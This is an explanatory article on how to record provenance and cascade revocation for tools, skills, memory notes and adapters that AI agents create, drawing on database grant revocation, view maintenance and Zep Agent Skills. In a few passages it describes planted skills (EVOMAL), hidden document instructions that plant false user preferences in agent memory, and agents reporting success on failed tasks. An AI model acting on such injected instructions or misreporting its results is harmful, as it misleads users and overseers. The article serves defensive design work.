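# Revoking tools and skills that AI agents create: provenance records, cascading invalidation and what survives

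## Agent-created tools and skills, and what it means to revoke one

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling programs, reading their output and choosing what to do next. Many agents now also save information for later use. An agent that has worked out how to repair a build script can save the method, so that it or another agent with access to the same store can reuse it later. Later entries in the store come to depend on earlier ones. One procedure calls another, a memory note repeats a figure that a program produced, and a training run uses the logs from all of them.

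Eventually, one of these entries will turn out to be wrong or malicious. Removing it from the store does not change the entries already made using it, which may be text, code, data or neural network weights.

A *tool* is executable code, or an interface, that an agent can call. A *skill* is a stored procedure, in text, code or both, that an agent loads and follows when a task requires it. Tools, skills, cached outputs, memory entries and sets of weights are all *items*. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers on skill libraries that change over time, instead defines a tool as something that usually comes from outside and a skill as something that the agent itself proposes, tests and maintains, so the same Python function can be either. Distinguishing them by form is more useful for revocation, where it matters whether an agent runs an item or reads it.

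### From a finished run to a stored skill

Voyager, a Minecraft-playing agent from 2023, kept programs that worked in a library for reuse, and by Li's coding it only ever added to that library. Newer systems are more selective about what they change. *SKILLSVOTE* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the full log of a run into subtasks, each with one objective, one main source of evidence about whether it worked, and at most one existing skill involved. For each subtask, the system records the outcome, what the outcome is attributed to (a skill, the agent's own exploration, or the environment), and which part is reusable. Only a successful subtask with a reusable part can change the library. The system merges subtasks that support the same lesson into one proposed change. It then edits the skill that the lesson extends, writes a new skill if no existing one covers the lesson, or does nothing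 if the evidence is weak.

The filter seems to matter. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, a library that grew this way during the test raised GPT-5.2's score from 51.1% to 53.7% and GPT-5.5's by only 0.9 points. A simpler method, which turned finished runs into skills without working out what deserved the credit, matched the gain for GPT-5.2 but lowered GPT-5.4 mini's score by 4.1 points.

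The stored record can be very small. In *OpenKAGE* (2026), where a group of agents share what they learn, a skill is one row in its author's library, containing a sentence on when to use it, the form of the call, the code, optional preconditions and a "verified" flag. The search index covers the sentence but not the code, so a later agent finds the skill by describing its own situation. OpenKAGE measures whether a call runs to completion, but no stage checks whether it did what the caller wanted. A function combined from several successful fragments can also enter the library before anyone has run it as a whole. Bad skills will therefore get in even when nobody is attacking the system.

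### The SKILL.md folder

In 2026, a skill is usually packaged as a folder containing a file named SKILL.md. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the format in October 2025, published the specification that December and still maintains it. According to *Skills are infrastructure, and a new open-source artifact class* (2026), a post from George Washington University's open-source office (GW OSPO), a few dozen products implement the format, including OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot, and community directories have indexed about 1.9 million public skills.

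Agent Skills' *Specification* requires each SKILL.md file to begin with a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. Other fields are optional. Prose instructions follow, with no restriction on their form. Optional subfolders hold scripts, reference documents and other resources such as templates. At startup, an agent reads only each skill's name and description, which take up roughly 100 tokens per skill (tokens are the word fragments in which models read text). It reads the whole of SKILL.md once it decides to use the skill, and opens the other files only as it needs them.

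The optional fields cover the licence, the environment that the skill requires, the tools that it may use without asking, and a free-form "metadata" map. None is designated for a *provenance record*, a stored account of the agent, prompt, inputs and earlier items that produced the skill. An author can put this record in the metadata map under any key, but two authors are unlikely to choose the same keys, so a program can't rely on finding a skill's parents there. Copying a skill only requires copying its folder.

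### The tool `fetch_rates` and what came from it

Suppose an agent has to compare suppliers' prices in several currencies. During this run, t1, it writes a short program that downloads exchange rates. The program works, and the agent saves it as a tool named `fetch_rates`. Over the following weeks, five more items are derived from it.

| Item | What it is | Connection to `fetch_rates` | Did anyone record it? |
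|---|---|---|---|
| `price_report` | a skill | calls the tool | yes |
| c1 | a cached table | holds the tool's output | yes |
| m1 | a memory note | an agent wrote it from c1 | yes, as a link from c1 |
| w1 | an adapter | 40 of its 1,000 training runs used the tool | yes |
| k1 | a copy of the code | a colleague pasted it into another repository | no |

An *adapter* is a small set of trained weights added to a base model. It can be stored and removed separately from the model, and LoRA is a common type.

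Each "yes" in the table marks an *influence edge*, a recorded link from one item to another that it helped produce. The first item is a *parent* of the second. An item's *descendants* are everything made from it, directly or through other items. To find the descendants of `fetch_rates`, a program starts there and follows every outgoing edge. The first step yields `price_report`, c1 and w1. The second step, from c1, yields m1. No edges lead further, so the program stops with four items. It does not reach t1, the tool's parent, because it follows only outgoing edges. If the run t1 had been the problem, the same procedure would have started there and reached the tool as well.

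The search also never reaches k1, which descends from `fetch_rates` although the record doesn't show it. k1 contains the entire tool, so if `fetch_rates` is dangerous, k1 is the most dangerous thing that came out of it. *MemTX* (2026), which describes a memory store that walks such a graph when someone retracts a record, acknowledges that a derivation nobody recorded never gets repaired. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026), which describes a method for withdrawing everything derived from a bad item, reports that losing only 1% of the edges produced a leak rate of 17.7% in its tests.

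One could also search for k1 by its *content hash*, a short fingerprint computed from an item's bytes. The hash will match a perfect copy if the searcher can look inside the other repository, but it stops matching as soon as the colleague renames a variable. Searching by name is no more reliable. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes an attack called EVOMAL in which an agent imitates a planted skill, saves the imitation under a new name and retrieves it for later tasks. The survey concludes that neither a skill's name nor its author shows whether its behaviour is legitimate.

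The colleague should have left a record like the one Duncan Brown of Syracuse University wrote when he adapted a scientific-writing skill for physics. GW OSPO gives that skill as an example and says it has more than a hundred forks, which are copies that people make to develop separately. In a file called HISTORY.md, Brown explained how he had designed his version and what had changed. This is far more than k1 has, but because the note sits with the copy, it helps a reader of the copy more than someone who starts from the original and wants to find every descendant.

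### Editing, deleting, withdrawing and revoking

Suppose someone notices that `fetch_rates` swaps two currencies. They could respond in four ways, which the literature does not always distinguish.

*Editing* changes the item's contents. If someone corrects the tool, future runs of `price_report` will also be right, because the skill calls the tool each time it runs. The table c1 keeps its wrong figures, m1 still repeats them, and w1 and k1 don't change. The corrected tool is also, strictly, a different item from the one people had checked. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes that an approved change to a loaded skill should produce a new artifact that needs fresh verification, and that the log should keep the content hashes from before and after the change.

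In practice, editing a skill looks like a weak remedy. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) covers 84,200 skills from GitHub and 750,898 commits, or saved changes. It compares scanner results from before and after developers changed a skill for security reasons, and only a small fraction of those changes came with a visible drop in risk. A scanner can miss a real improvement, so this doesn't prove that the changes failed. Most of the skills received little maintenance, even though the sample leans towards better-maintained skills by excluding those with three commits or fewer.

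*Deleting* a tool removes its bytes but leaves all its descendants in place, so `price_report` now calls something that no longer exists. An agent that reads the log of t1 next week may well write the same tool again. To prevent that, a system can replace the deleted item with a *tombstone*, a marker showing that the system should not serve or recreate the item.

*Withdrawing* a tool or skill makes it unavailable while someone decides what to do with it. Withdrawal is quick and reversible, so it suits the first hour after a problem is found, when nobody yet knows how bad the tool is. Deletion can happen separately, as it does in Zep Agent Skills, the system described in *Learning by Doing* (2026). When a person deletes the log a skill came from, the skill becomes unavailable at once, and a background job removes the deleted content afterwards.

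*Revoking* an item means deciding that nobody may use it any longer, whether or not its bytes still exist. An organisation may keep the bytes of a revoked tool, for instance to compare them with suspected copies. Somebody must have the authority to make that decision, and something must enforce it. In *OpenKAGE*, an agent may retire only the skills that it wrote, and the schedule ensures that no agent begins a day by calling a skill that its author retired overnight. *Transitive invalidation* is revocation that extends to all the descendants of the revoked item.

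Li uses one word, "prune", for both removing a skill from a library and quarantining it. That is good enough for comparing research systems but too coarse for an operator who must decide what to do with c1. *MemTX* distinguishes revocation from quarantine. When a source record is invalidated, the beliefs derived from it count as revoked, while summaries and shared copies are quarantined until the system can rebuild them from the surviving sources.

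### How common lineage records are

Stored edges were enough to find the four descendants of `fetch_rates`. Li doesn't say what percentage of real systems store such edges, and the survey's coding sheet has columns for artifact type, trigger and storage, among others, but none for lineage. The indirect evidence suggests that complete records are rare. Li lists lineage among five things that a changing library needs and that an earlier definition of a skill left out, and names four systems that use it: AgentDevel, PSN, Memento and Trace2Skill. On safety, Li reports no full audit at the level of single operations, meaning a log of every addition, edit, merger, split and removal. The survey classes the nearest candidate, an audited skill graph called ASG-SI, as a design, not a tested defence.

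Even where lineage exists, it may be the wrong kind. Li's lineage field records which version of a skill supersedes which, so an operator can restore last week's `fetch_rates`. Similarly, PSN automatically undoes a restructuring of its skills if success on three recent tasks falls by more than 20%. But an operator can't follow a chain of versions from the tool to c1 or w1. Li also points out that ordinary version control shows who changed a file and when, but not which run or test justified admitting the skill.

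Two systems published after the survey's cutoff of 31 May 2026 record somewhat more provenance. *FlowEvo* (2026) stores the source task in each skill's record, which would preserve the link from t1 to `fetch_rates`. *SkillWiki* (2026) lets users browse a graph that connects skills with their knowledge sources, tools, validation records and earlier versions. An operator could probably use such a graph to trace from the tool to `price_report`, but it would need additional edges to cover cached tables, memory notes and adapters.

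### What to record, what to invalidate, what survives

Eight cases, from database permissions in 1976 to agent systems of 2026, bear on three questions.

A system should record an item's sources when it makes the item. Recording the edge to k1 would have taken one line on the day of the copying. Months later, when somebody wants that edge, the colleague may have left and the log may have expired.

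Invalidating all four recorded descendants of a revoked tool is cautious, but it can be wasteful. `price_report` might work just as well with another source of exchange rates. In that case it has a second *support*, a set of parents sufficient to justify keeping it. The adapter w1 is a harder case. Of its 1,000 training runs, 960 did not involve the tool, but no one can cleanly remove the effects of the other 40 from its weights. Li argues more generally that a skill cannot be pruned precisely once it is stored in weights. Li also warns that removing an item from a dependency graph is itself risky, since other items may need it.

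*Residue* is whatever influence of a revoked item remains after the revocation. In the example, k1 is certainly residue, and so is w1 for as long as anyone keeps it in service. Some residue lies outside every store. If `price_report` has already sent a customer a quotation in the wrong currency, the customer would still have it, and *MemTX* would log the message as a leaked effect that nobody can reverse.

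## Database grants: the first algorithm for cascading revocation

Whether `price_report` should survive the loss of `fetch_rates` depends on whether it has a second support. Database designers faced the same problem with permissions in the 1970s. In System R, IBM's experimental relational database, users granted access to each other instead of relying on a central administrator. Whoever created a table had full rights over it and could pass them to other people, who could pass them on again. When someone in the middle of such a chain lost a right, the system had to work out who else should lose it.

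In *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System*, Griffiths and Wade (1976) designed the GRANT and REVOKE commands. GRANT gives a user one or more privileges on a table, such as reading, inserting or deleting rows. If the grant includes the *grant option*, the recipient may grant those privileges to others. REVOKE takes a privilege back, and users can revoke only grants they made.

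System R needed at most two rows per user and table to check access, one for the privileges the user could pass on and one for the rest. Revocation also required it to store who made each grant and when. The system wrote this provenance record for permissions at the time of the grant.

### As if the grant had never been made

Griffiths and Wade define the result of a revocation as the permissions that would exist if the revoked grant had never been made. These are the permissions left after a hypothetical rerun of the full history of grants, from the beginning, without the revoked one. A later grant fails in the rerun if its maker would have lacked the privilege.

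System R doesn't actually rerun anything. Each grant carries a timestamp, and a short recursive algorithm does the work:

1. Delete the revoked grant.
2. Among the recipient's remaining grants of the same privilege with the grant option, find the earliest. If none remains, use the present time.
3. Revoke every grant of the privilege that the recipient made before that time, starting again at step 1 for each of them.

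Suppose that A creates a table and that five grants of one privilege follow, all with the grant option.

| Time | Grant |
|---|---|
| 10 | A to B |
| 15 | A to C |
| 20 | B to D |
| 25 | D to E |
| 30 | C to D |

At time 40, A revokes B's privilege. B has no other source, so the algorithm also revokes B's grant to D. D keeps the privilege because it still holds C's grant from time 30. But D made its grant to E at time 25, when D's only authority came from B. That grant fails in the imaginary rerun, so the algorithm revokes it, and E loses the privilege because it has no other source. If D repeats the grant at time 41, it will succeed.

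Two simpler rules give different answers. Revoking everything downstream of B, as a search over influence edges would, also removes D's privilege. If everyone still connected to A keeps the privilege, then E keeps it through C and D.

Ronald Fagin's *On an Authorization Mechanism* (1978) corrected a mistake in the original design. If the same person made the same grant twice, Griffiths and Wade kept only the earlier timestamp. Suppose B grants a privilege to X at time 5, X grants it to Y at 10, A grants it to X at 15, and X grants it to Y again at 20. The system discards the grant made at 20. When B later revokes X's privilege, X's earliest remaining authority dates from 15, so the algorithm revokes the grant made at 10 and Y loses the privilege. Had B never made its grant, the grant made at 20 would still have succeeded, so Y should keep the privilege. Keeping only the later timestamp would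 fail in other cases. If Y had granted the privilege to someone at time 12, for example, that grant would appear to predate Y's authority. Fagin's version keeps both grants, and he proved it correct.

*The Griffith-Wade Scheme*, a set of course slides from Purdue University, describes the grant and revoke mechanism as essentially unchanged in later database systems.

### Why counting fails when supports form a loop

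To save space, a system could store only the number of supports each item has and remove the item when that number reaches zero. Gupta, Mumick and Subrahmanian (*Maintaining Views Incrementally*, 1993) gave such an algorithm for database views, which are tables that a query computes from other tables. For each row, the algorithm stores the number of ways the query can derive it. Keeping this number takes little or no work beyond deriving the row. They offered the algorithm only for views without recursion, whose rows never help to derive one another.

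Recursion matters because two items can support each other. Suppose an agent writes a memory note n1 from a web page s, then writes a note n2 from n1. Later, while reviewing its memory, it records n2 as further evidence for n1, so n1 has two supports and n2 has one. When an operator revokes s, the support count for n1 falls to one and the count for n2 stays at one, so both notes remain in the store although nothing outside the pair supports either.

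System R timestamps grants so that users cannot keep a revoked privilege by granting it to each other in a circle. Suppose A grants a privilege to X, X grants it to Y, Y grants it back to X at time 15, and X then grants it to Z. When A revokes X's privilege, the algorithm's first pass removes only X's grant to Y, which was made before time 15. X's grant to Z was made later, so Y's grant to X still seems to justify it. The second pass removes Y's grant to X, and the third removes X's grant to Z. Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia (1997), in *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases*, state formally that one grant supports another only if it came earlier. Every valid grant therefore traces back through earlier and earlier grants to the table's creator, and no grant can support itself.

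For recursive views, Gupta and his co-authors proposed *delete-and-rederive*. It first deletes everything that the revoked source might have affected, including some items that should stay. It then restores any deleted items that it can derive again from what is left. In the notes example, it deletes n1 and n2 and restores neither, because each can be derived only from something already gone. If n2 also had support from a signed invoice, the algorithm would restore n2 from the invoice and then n1 from n2.

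Delete-and-rederive gives a different answer from System R for the five grants. It removes the privileges of B, D and E, restores D's through C, and then restores E's through D. The answers differ because delete-and-rederive's rules ignore time unless someone writes it into them. System R's answer is better for permissions, since D had no valid privilege to grant at time 25, but delete-and-rederive's is often better for memory notes. If one note copied a figure from another at time 25, and the figure gained a reliable source at time 30 without changing, the copy is now as well supported as the original.

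Deleting too much and then restoring it can be slow when most of the affected items have other supports. *Optimised Maintenance of Datalog Materialisations* (2017) describes an algorithm that reduces this work by keeping two counts for each derived fact. The first counts nonrecursive derivations. If it is above zero after the update, the fact still holds and the algorithm never deletes it. The second counts recursive derivations, so the algorithm doesn't have to search the rules for ways to restore each deleted fact.

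Artificial intelligence researchers had met the problem earlier. Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) described a program that keeps a list of justifications for each belief. A belief is "in" if at least one justification holds without leading back to the belief itself, and "out" otherwise. When a justification fails, the program re-examines the beliefs that depended on it and looks for non-circular support. It would find none for n1 and n2, so both would be out.

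When a belief goes out, Doyle's program keeps it in the store with its justifications, and the belief can come back in if one of them holds again. This makes "out" similar to withdrawal. A justification can also require some other belief to be out. For example, an agent might store an instruction to use last month's exchange rates when no live source is available. Revoking `fetch_rates` would then activate this instruction, so an operator should check what a revocation activates as well as what it disables.

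### Supports as polynomials

Counting doesn't record which sources an item depends on. *Provenance Semirings* (2007), by Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, keeps that information in a polynomial with one variable per source. Variables are multiplied when their sources are needed together and added when the sources are alternatives.

For the five grants, let b stand for A's grant to B, c for A's grant to C, x for B's grant to D, y for C's grant to D, and z for D's grant to E. D's privilege is then

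bx + cy

because D can trace it through B or through C. Ignoring the times, E's privilege is

z(bx + cy) = bxz + cyz.

When A revokes B's privilege, b becomes zero. D is left with cy and E with cyz, so both keep the privilege, as they do under delete-and-rederive. System R would not include the term cyz, because z came before y. E would then have only bxz, which becomes zero, so E would lose the privilege.

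The same formula covers other revocations. Setting c to zero instead leaves D with bx and E with bxz. Setting every variable to one gives the number of derivations, which is all the counting algorithm stores.

Polynomials also explain why the loop between n1 and n2 should disappear. Let u stand for the link from n2 to n1, and v for the link from n1 to n2. Then n1 = s + u·n2 and n2 = v·n1. Substituting one equation into the other again and again gives an infinite series:

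n1 = s(1 + uv + (uv)² + …)

Every term contains s. Setting s to zero removes the whole series, however often the notes cite each other.

In practice, the polynomial can become very large when multiplied out. An item that needs 20 inputs, each with two alternative sources, has 2²⁰ combinations of supports, which is over a million. The same polynomial takes only 40 variables to write as a product of 20 brackets, so a system that stores alternative supports should avoid multiplying the brackets out.

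### Alternative supports in agent memory

*Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) applies alternative supports to agents that keep memories between sessions. It addresses agents that make false statements about themselves or their users. For instance, a hidden instruction in a document might claim that the user likes to share data publicly. The agent summarises the claim into the user's profile, and in a later session it tells the user that they asked for public sharing. Repeatedly retrieving and summarising such a claim can also make it appear to confirm itself.

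He and Yu store evidence and claims in a graph, with an edge from each dependency to whatever depends on it. Every claim has a family of *complete dependency alternatives*. Each alternative is a set containing everything that one line of support needs, back to the original sources. For D's privilege, the family would be {b, x} and {c, y}, one set for each term of the polynomial. A claim keeps valid support if and only if at least one of its sets meets the system's policy and contains nothing revoked.

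The operation revoke(e) marks the source e as revoked by adding an entry to the record, which creates a new version of the agent's state and leaves earlier entries unchanged. The system must then recompute the support for every claim that depends on e. A claim with no other surviving support stays in the history, but the agent may no longer use it to support a statement. A query about it returns "Unknown", which means that the system has no recorded support for the claim, not that the claim is false. A separate operation, erase(e), records that a source has become unavailable.

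A stricter policy can require two independent sources instead of accepting one surviving alternative. He and Yu count sources as independent only if they share no origin that the policy recognises, so three summaries of one web page count as a single source. The same check would be useful for `price_report`. If its backup source of exchange rates copies its figures from the website that `fetch_rates` reads, the backup offers little protection when that website is the problem.

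He and Yu assume that their graph has no loops, which is reasonable if the system never changes a stored version. When an agent rewrites n1 using n2, it creates a new version of n1 that depends on n2, which depends on the old n1. Every version then depends only on earlier ones, as in System R. A store that links names rather than versions would still show a loop.

He and Yu tested their method on only 24 handwritten cases, of which 19 offered the agent an unsafe statement and five offered a properly supported one. The method let none of the 19 through without qualification and passed all five supported statements. A rule based only on source labels let 18 of the 19 through. Only two cases concern revocation. In one, a claim loses its support after a revocation upstream, and the system blocks it. In the other, a claim loses one of its three sources and still meets the requirement of two.

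These results confirm that the program follows the rule in cases its designers chose. The program is given a list of original sources for each claim and does not traverse the graph itself, and He and Yu did not test it with a working agent. The tests therefore do not show how often the recorded alternatives would be complete. When a dependency is missing, the system keeps a claim it should revoke, as happens with k1, and when an alternative is missing, it removes a claim it could have kept.

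### Where tools differ from permissions

Revoking `fetch_rates` stops future calls but leaves its earlier output in c1 and m1. System R has a similar problem, because its rule about the imaginary rerun covers only the tables that record permissions, not the data. If E inserted 200 rows while holding the privilege, the rows stay after E loses it. Griffiths and Wade also did not try to stop an authorised user from copying data into a table that other people could read, so revocation in System R would not reach a copy like k1 either.

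Their treatment of views is a closer match for tools. System R computes a view's rows from the underlying tables each time someone queries it, and a system table records which tables each view uses. If the person who defined a view loses every privilege on one of those tables, System R drops the view, along with any views built on it and any grants of them. If the person keeps some privileges, System R recalculates what they may do with the view. `price_report` resembles a view because it calls `fetch_rates` each time it runs. The table c1 is more like a copy, so somebody has to delete it or fill it with new figures.

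The imaginary rerun is hard to apply to agents. In System R it has one definite result, because each grant either succeeds or fails. But nobody can say what the agent would have done in run t1 if it had never written `fetch_rates`. It might have written a better tool, found the rates on a website, or given up. An operator can rebuild c1 from another source, but can't recover the store that would have existed without the tool.

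A second source of support also protects an agent's items less well than it protects permissions. D receives the same privilege from C as from B, but an item can keep content from a revoked source even when another source still justifies the item. Suppose an agent writes a skill from two tutorials, either of which would have been enough, and one contains a malicious instruction. After that tutorial is revoked, the other still justifies having a skill on the subject, but the stored text may include the instruction. If the revoked source was only unreliable and another source confirms the item's content, keeping the item is reasonable. If the source was malicious, an operator should rebuild the item from the remaining sources.

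Griffiths and Wade included an option that is useful against malicious sources. A user can attach a label to a grant, and recipients can pass the privilege on under the same label. Revoking the labelled grant then removes all the grants made under that label further down, unless they are supported by an independent grant with the same label. Holding the same privilege from someone else under a different label, or none, isn't enough. Labels were meant to give grantors more control. Without them, a grantor can't predict whether a revocation will reach the people a recipient passed the privilege to, because the grantor can't see what other grants the recipient has received. An agent system could likewise label everything made from an untrusted source and ignore alternative supports if that source turns out to be malicious.

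Even a permission can briefly outlast its revocation. System R checks a user's access to a table once per transaction (a group of commands treated as a unit) and keeps the result until the transaction ends, so a revocation in the meantime doesn't affect that transaction. Similarly, an agent that has already read a skill into its working text can still use it after the skill is revoked. He and Yu's design covers statements that an agent prepares before a revocation. If the stored state has changed since the agent started its answer, the system must check the answer again or present it as applying to an earlier time.

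### When a revocation should cascade

Cascading revocation can do a lot of unnecessary damage. Bertino and colleagues consider a person who changes jobs within an organisation and therefore loses some privileges. Under the System R rule, everyone who depended on that person's grants also loses access, and application programs that rely on those grants become invalid. Someone then has to reissue all the grants, even though they were sound when the person made them.

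Bertino and colleagues propose a *non-cascading* revocation, in which the person who revokes takes over the grants that depended on the revoked one. If A revokes B's privilege this way at time 40, the system rewrites B's grant to D as a grant from A, still dated 20. D's grant to E at time 25 is therefore valid, and only B loses the privilege. However, the record then names A as the maker of a grant that A never made. They suggest telling A about such grants, or keeping a log of who originally made them.

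*Revocations* (Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues, 2001) classifies revocation schemes by three choices, which Cramer and Casini describe in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*. *Propagation* determines whether a revocation affects only the direct recipient or cascades to everyone who depends on that recipient. *Dominance* determines whether it also overrides grants from other people whose own rights depend on the person revoking. *Resilience* determines whether it deletes a permission, so that someone else can grant it again, or leaves a lasting prohibition. Each choice has two options, so there are eight schemes.

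A lasting prohibition on a permission works like a tombstone for a deleted tool. Bertino and colleagues also use prohibitions to suspend permissions temporarily. In their model, a prohibition blocks a user's permissions without deleting them, and the permissions work again when someone lifts it. But the block doesn't spread to people who received grants from that user. A prohibition on `fetch_rates` would therefore suspend the tool but leave c1 and m1 in use during the investigation, when people most need protection from wrong figures.

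Cramer and Casini also found that some of the eight schemes give different results depending on who acts first. Suppose A has granted a permission to both B and C. B is about to grant the same permission to C, just as A is about to revoke B's permission under a scheme that cascades and overrides other grants. C keeps the permission if A acts first, but if B acts first, C loses even the permission A granted directly. Agents that share a store would often run into such cases, since they write to it at the same time and nobody controls the order.

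The reason for a revocation is the best guide to whether it should cascade. In Cramer and Casini's examples, the earlier grants of an employee who moves to another position should stay, while those of a user who has abused their rights should go. Replacing `fetch_rates` with a faster program that returns the same figures is like the change of position, so nothing derived from the tool needs to change. Finding that the tool was malicious is like the abuse of rights, so everything derived from it should go until someone has checked it. An honest error, such as the swapped currencies, falls between these cases, so c1 and m1 have to go, but `price_report` can stay once someone has corrected the tool.

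## Zep Agent Skills: recording where a generated skill came from

Every rule for cascading a revocation depends on a record of which items came from which. System R could keep this record with almost no extra work, because a GRANT command names the privilege and the recipient, and the system knows who issued it. An agent that writes a skill reads a large amount of text and then produces a new file, without issuing any command that records which text the skill came from.

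Zep Agent Skills, a product from a company that sells memory services for AI agents, turns logs of finished tasks into skills. While generating a skill, it records the skill's origin by linking parts of the skill to the logged events that support them. *Learning by Doing*, a paper whose six authors all work for Zep, describes the service.

### From a trace to a skill

The process begins with a *trace*, the log of one attempt at a task. The *runtime* is the program that calls the model, executes the tools and returns their results. It logs events in order, including tool calls and their results, and closes the trace with an outcome such as success or failure. If the agent retries a task, Zep groups the attempts, so a failure followed by a success counts as only one piece of support.

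Agents sometimes report success on tasks that failed, so Zep stores the reported outcome separately from its *verification strength*, which depends on who checked it. An agent's report on its own work counts as self-reported, while a check by a registered tool, an authorised person or an external system such as a test suite counts as independent. Zep sets the strength based on the submitter's identity and ignores any strength the submitter claims. Only independently verified successes can support a new skill.

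This shows who gave the verdict but doesn't show that the verdict is right. If a test suite had confirmed that `fetch_rates` downloaded some rates, without comparing them with another source, run t1 would count as strong evidence even though the tool swaps two currencies.

Next, a language model summarises the trace, citing events for each claim, and ordinary code removes any claim that it can't match to an event. The summary helps Zep choose relevant traces but never counts as evidence. A model in the *Reflector* role then proposes a new skill, a change to part of an existing one, a merger, a record of a conflict, or no change. It must cite events for each claim and replace details such as customers' names with placeholders. Code checks that the cited events exist, and a model in the *Curator* role judges whether they support each claim.

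Scanners check the proposal before it reaches the Curator, and the finished skill before admission. They use fixed rules and a model to look for private data and for instructions that came from a tool's output. They should catch a web page's instruction to email the agent's passwords somewhere, but would probably miss an exchange rate that is plausible but wrong.

By default, Zep admits a skill automatically if it passes these checks. A customer can require a person's approval for every skill, or only for those that use certain tools. Each admitted change creates a new version and leaves the earlier ones readable. One successful attempt is enough for a skill, though Zep labels such a skill "provisional" and ranks it lower in search. The ranking uses a weight

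w = (k·n/(n + 1) + s)/(k + t),

where n is the number of separate attempts that support the skill, t is the number of later uses with a verified outcome, s is how many of those succeeded, and k is a constant that sets how much the original evidence counts. If k is 4, a skill based on one attempt starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.33 after two verified failures. It moves down the search results but agents can still find it, so a low weight isn't a withdrawal.

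When an agent uses a skill, the runtime can log a *skill use*, which links the exact version to the trace of the new task. Finding the skill in a search doesn't count as using it.

### What happens when someone deletes a trace

Zep stores citations that link a skill's fields to events in earlier traces, and skill-use records that link a skill version to later traces. It also lists which traces the Reflector read during its run and which it left out.

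When a person deletes a trace or an event, Zep uses the citations to find the skills it must withdraw, then schedules a repair of each one. The citations should also make repairs easier. If the deleted event supported only one step of an eight-step procedure, a reviewer can see that the other seven still have their evidence.

But this rule covers only skills that cite the deleted evidence. Suppose Zep compiles skill A from trace t1, an agent uses A during a later task, and Zep compiles skill B from the trace of that task. B cites the later trace, so deleting t1 withdraws A and leaves B in use. The skill-use record connects A to the later trace, so a program could find B by following that record as well as the citations, but the deletion rule doesn't require this.

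Another gap is that copied skills carry no record of where they came from. Zep keeps the citations in its own database because a Markdown file can't hold access rules, version history and links to evidence in a form that the service can enforce. Agents receive a SKILL.md file without the citations, so anyone who copies the file elsewhere, like the colleague who made k1, gets only the procedure.

### What Zep's evaluation measured

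Zep tested whether the skills help agents on three benchmarks. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted each task, the service compiled skills from the successful attempts, and three cheaper models then attempted the same tasks with and without the skills. The skills raised the pass rate by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points in all 26 combinations of model, reasoning effort and benchmark.

The average gain was 8.6 points on a benchmark of 97 customer-support tasks for a bank. Four of the eight results remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The gain was 17.0 points on tasks Opus had solved in all four attempts and 0.6 points on tasks it had never solved. These results mostly show that a cheaper model can repeat what a stronger one has already done. A smaller test offers better evidence of transfer to new tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small model, learned from its own runs in a text-based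 household game, and its success rate in unfamiliar rooms rose from 42.8% to 75.4%. With a more helpful worked example in the prompt, the rate rose from 74.6% to 82.8%.

None of these experiments involved deleting a trace, planting a malicious event or checking whether the citations were complete. The evidence that the skills are useful is fairly good, though it comes from the seller. The only evidence for the provenance links is a description of their design.

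Citations can help a reviewer trace a mistake in a generated skill, but they don't prevent it. In one case, two versions of a task needed opposite rules, one for items that were "liked and downloaded" and the other for items that were "liked or downloaded". The compiler kept only one of the rules, and the resulting skill made some models worse at the task.

### A provenance record for `fetch_rates`

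Zep's citations help when the evidence for a skill is bad, but an operator may have other reasons to revoke tools or skills. A model release might turn out to write insecure code, someone might tamper with a system prompt, or an attacker might use a stolen account to approve tools. To find the affected items, the operator needs to search by model, prompt or approver, so the record needs a field for each.

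In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published *PROV DM*, a general vocabulary for provenance records. It has three basic types. An *entity* is a thing, such as a file. An *activity* is something that happens over time, such as a run. An *agent* is a person, organisation or piece of software that bears some responsibility for the activity. The table shows a record for `fetch_rates` with invented values.

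| Field | Value for `fetch_rates` | PROV term |
|---|---|---|
| Item and version | `fetch_rates`, version 1 | entity |
| Content hash | hash of the code, 7be2… | attribute of the entity |
| Run | t1 | activity, linked by *wasGeneratedBy* |
| Agent and model version | purchasing agent, model release 2026-02 | agent, linked by *wasAssociatedWith* |
| Prompt digest | hash of the system prompt, c05d…; hash of the task, 19fa… | attributes of entities that the run *used* |
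| Inputs read | 40 items, each with its version and hash | *used* |
| Parent items | a documentation page (version of 1 March), `retry_download` version 3, memory note m0 version 2 | *wasDerivedFrom* |
| Approver | J. Ortiz | agent, associated with an approval activity |
| Time | 3 March 2026, 10:41 | time of generation |
| Signature | made with the runtime's key, over all the other fields | attribute of the record |

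A prompt digest is a hash of the prompt. It lets an operator find every item made with the same prompt without storing private text in each record. The system prompt needs its own hash, because a single hash of the whole prompt would change with every task.

PROV treats a record as an entity too, so one can also state who wrote it. Here that would be the runtime. Copying has its own term, *quotation*, a type of derivation in which someone repeats some or all of an earlier item. The missing link to k1 would look like this:

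`wasDerivedFrom(k1, fetch_rates_v1, [prov:type='prov:Quotation'])`

A stored skill that the agent follows can appear in PROV as the run's *plan* instead of as something the run used. A search that follows only *used* and *wasDerivedFrom* would then miss the skill, so the runtime should also list it as an input.

The PROV term closest to revocation is *wasInvalidatedBy*. An invalidated entity is no longer available for use but may still exist, like an expired voucher. The term therefore fits an organisation that revokes a tool but keeps its bytes. PROV also requires every use of an entity to come before its invalidation, so a log entry for a later use shows that some agent got past the revocation.

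The term fits withdrawal less well, because an invalidated entity can't become available again. An operator would have to record a withdrawal as a separate status, or create a new entity when restoring the tool. PROV can also express that c1 came from `fetch_rates`, but invalidating the tool doesn't invalidate c1, so the operator has to handle the cascade.

### Why the runtime should write the record

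The runtime assembles the text that the model reads, so it can identify which items and versions the agent received. The agent may not have access to its own model version, and it can be wrong about what it did.

*From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (Hu, Liang and Zhu, 2026) describes a safeguard against such mistakes in a system where agents learn to use desktop programs. After each run, a language model turns the log into a structured list of facts, including which skills the agent called. The system then removes any listed calls that aren't in the runtime's log and adds any that the model left out.

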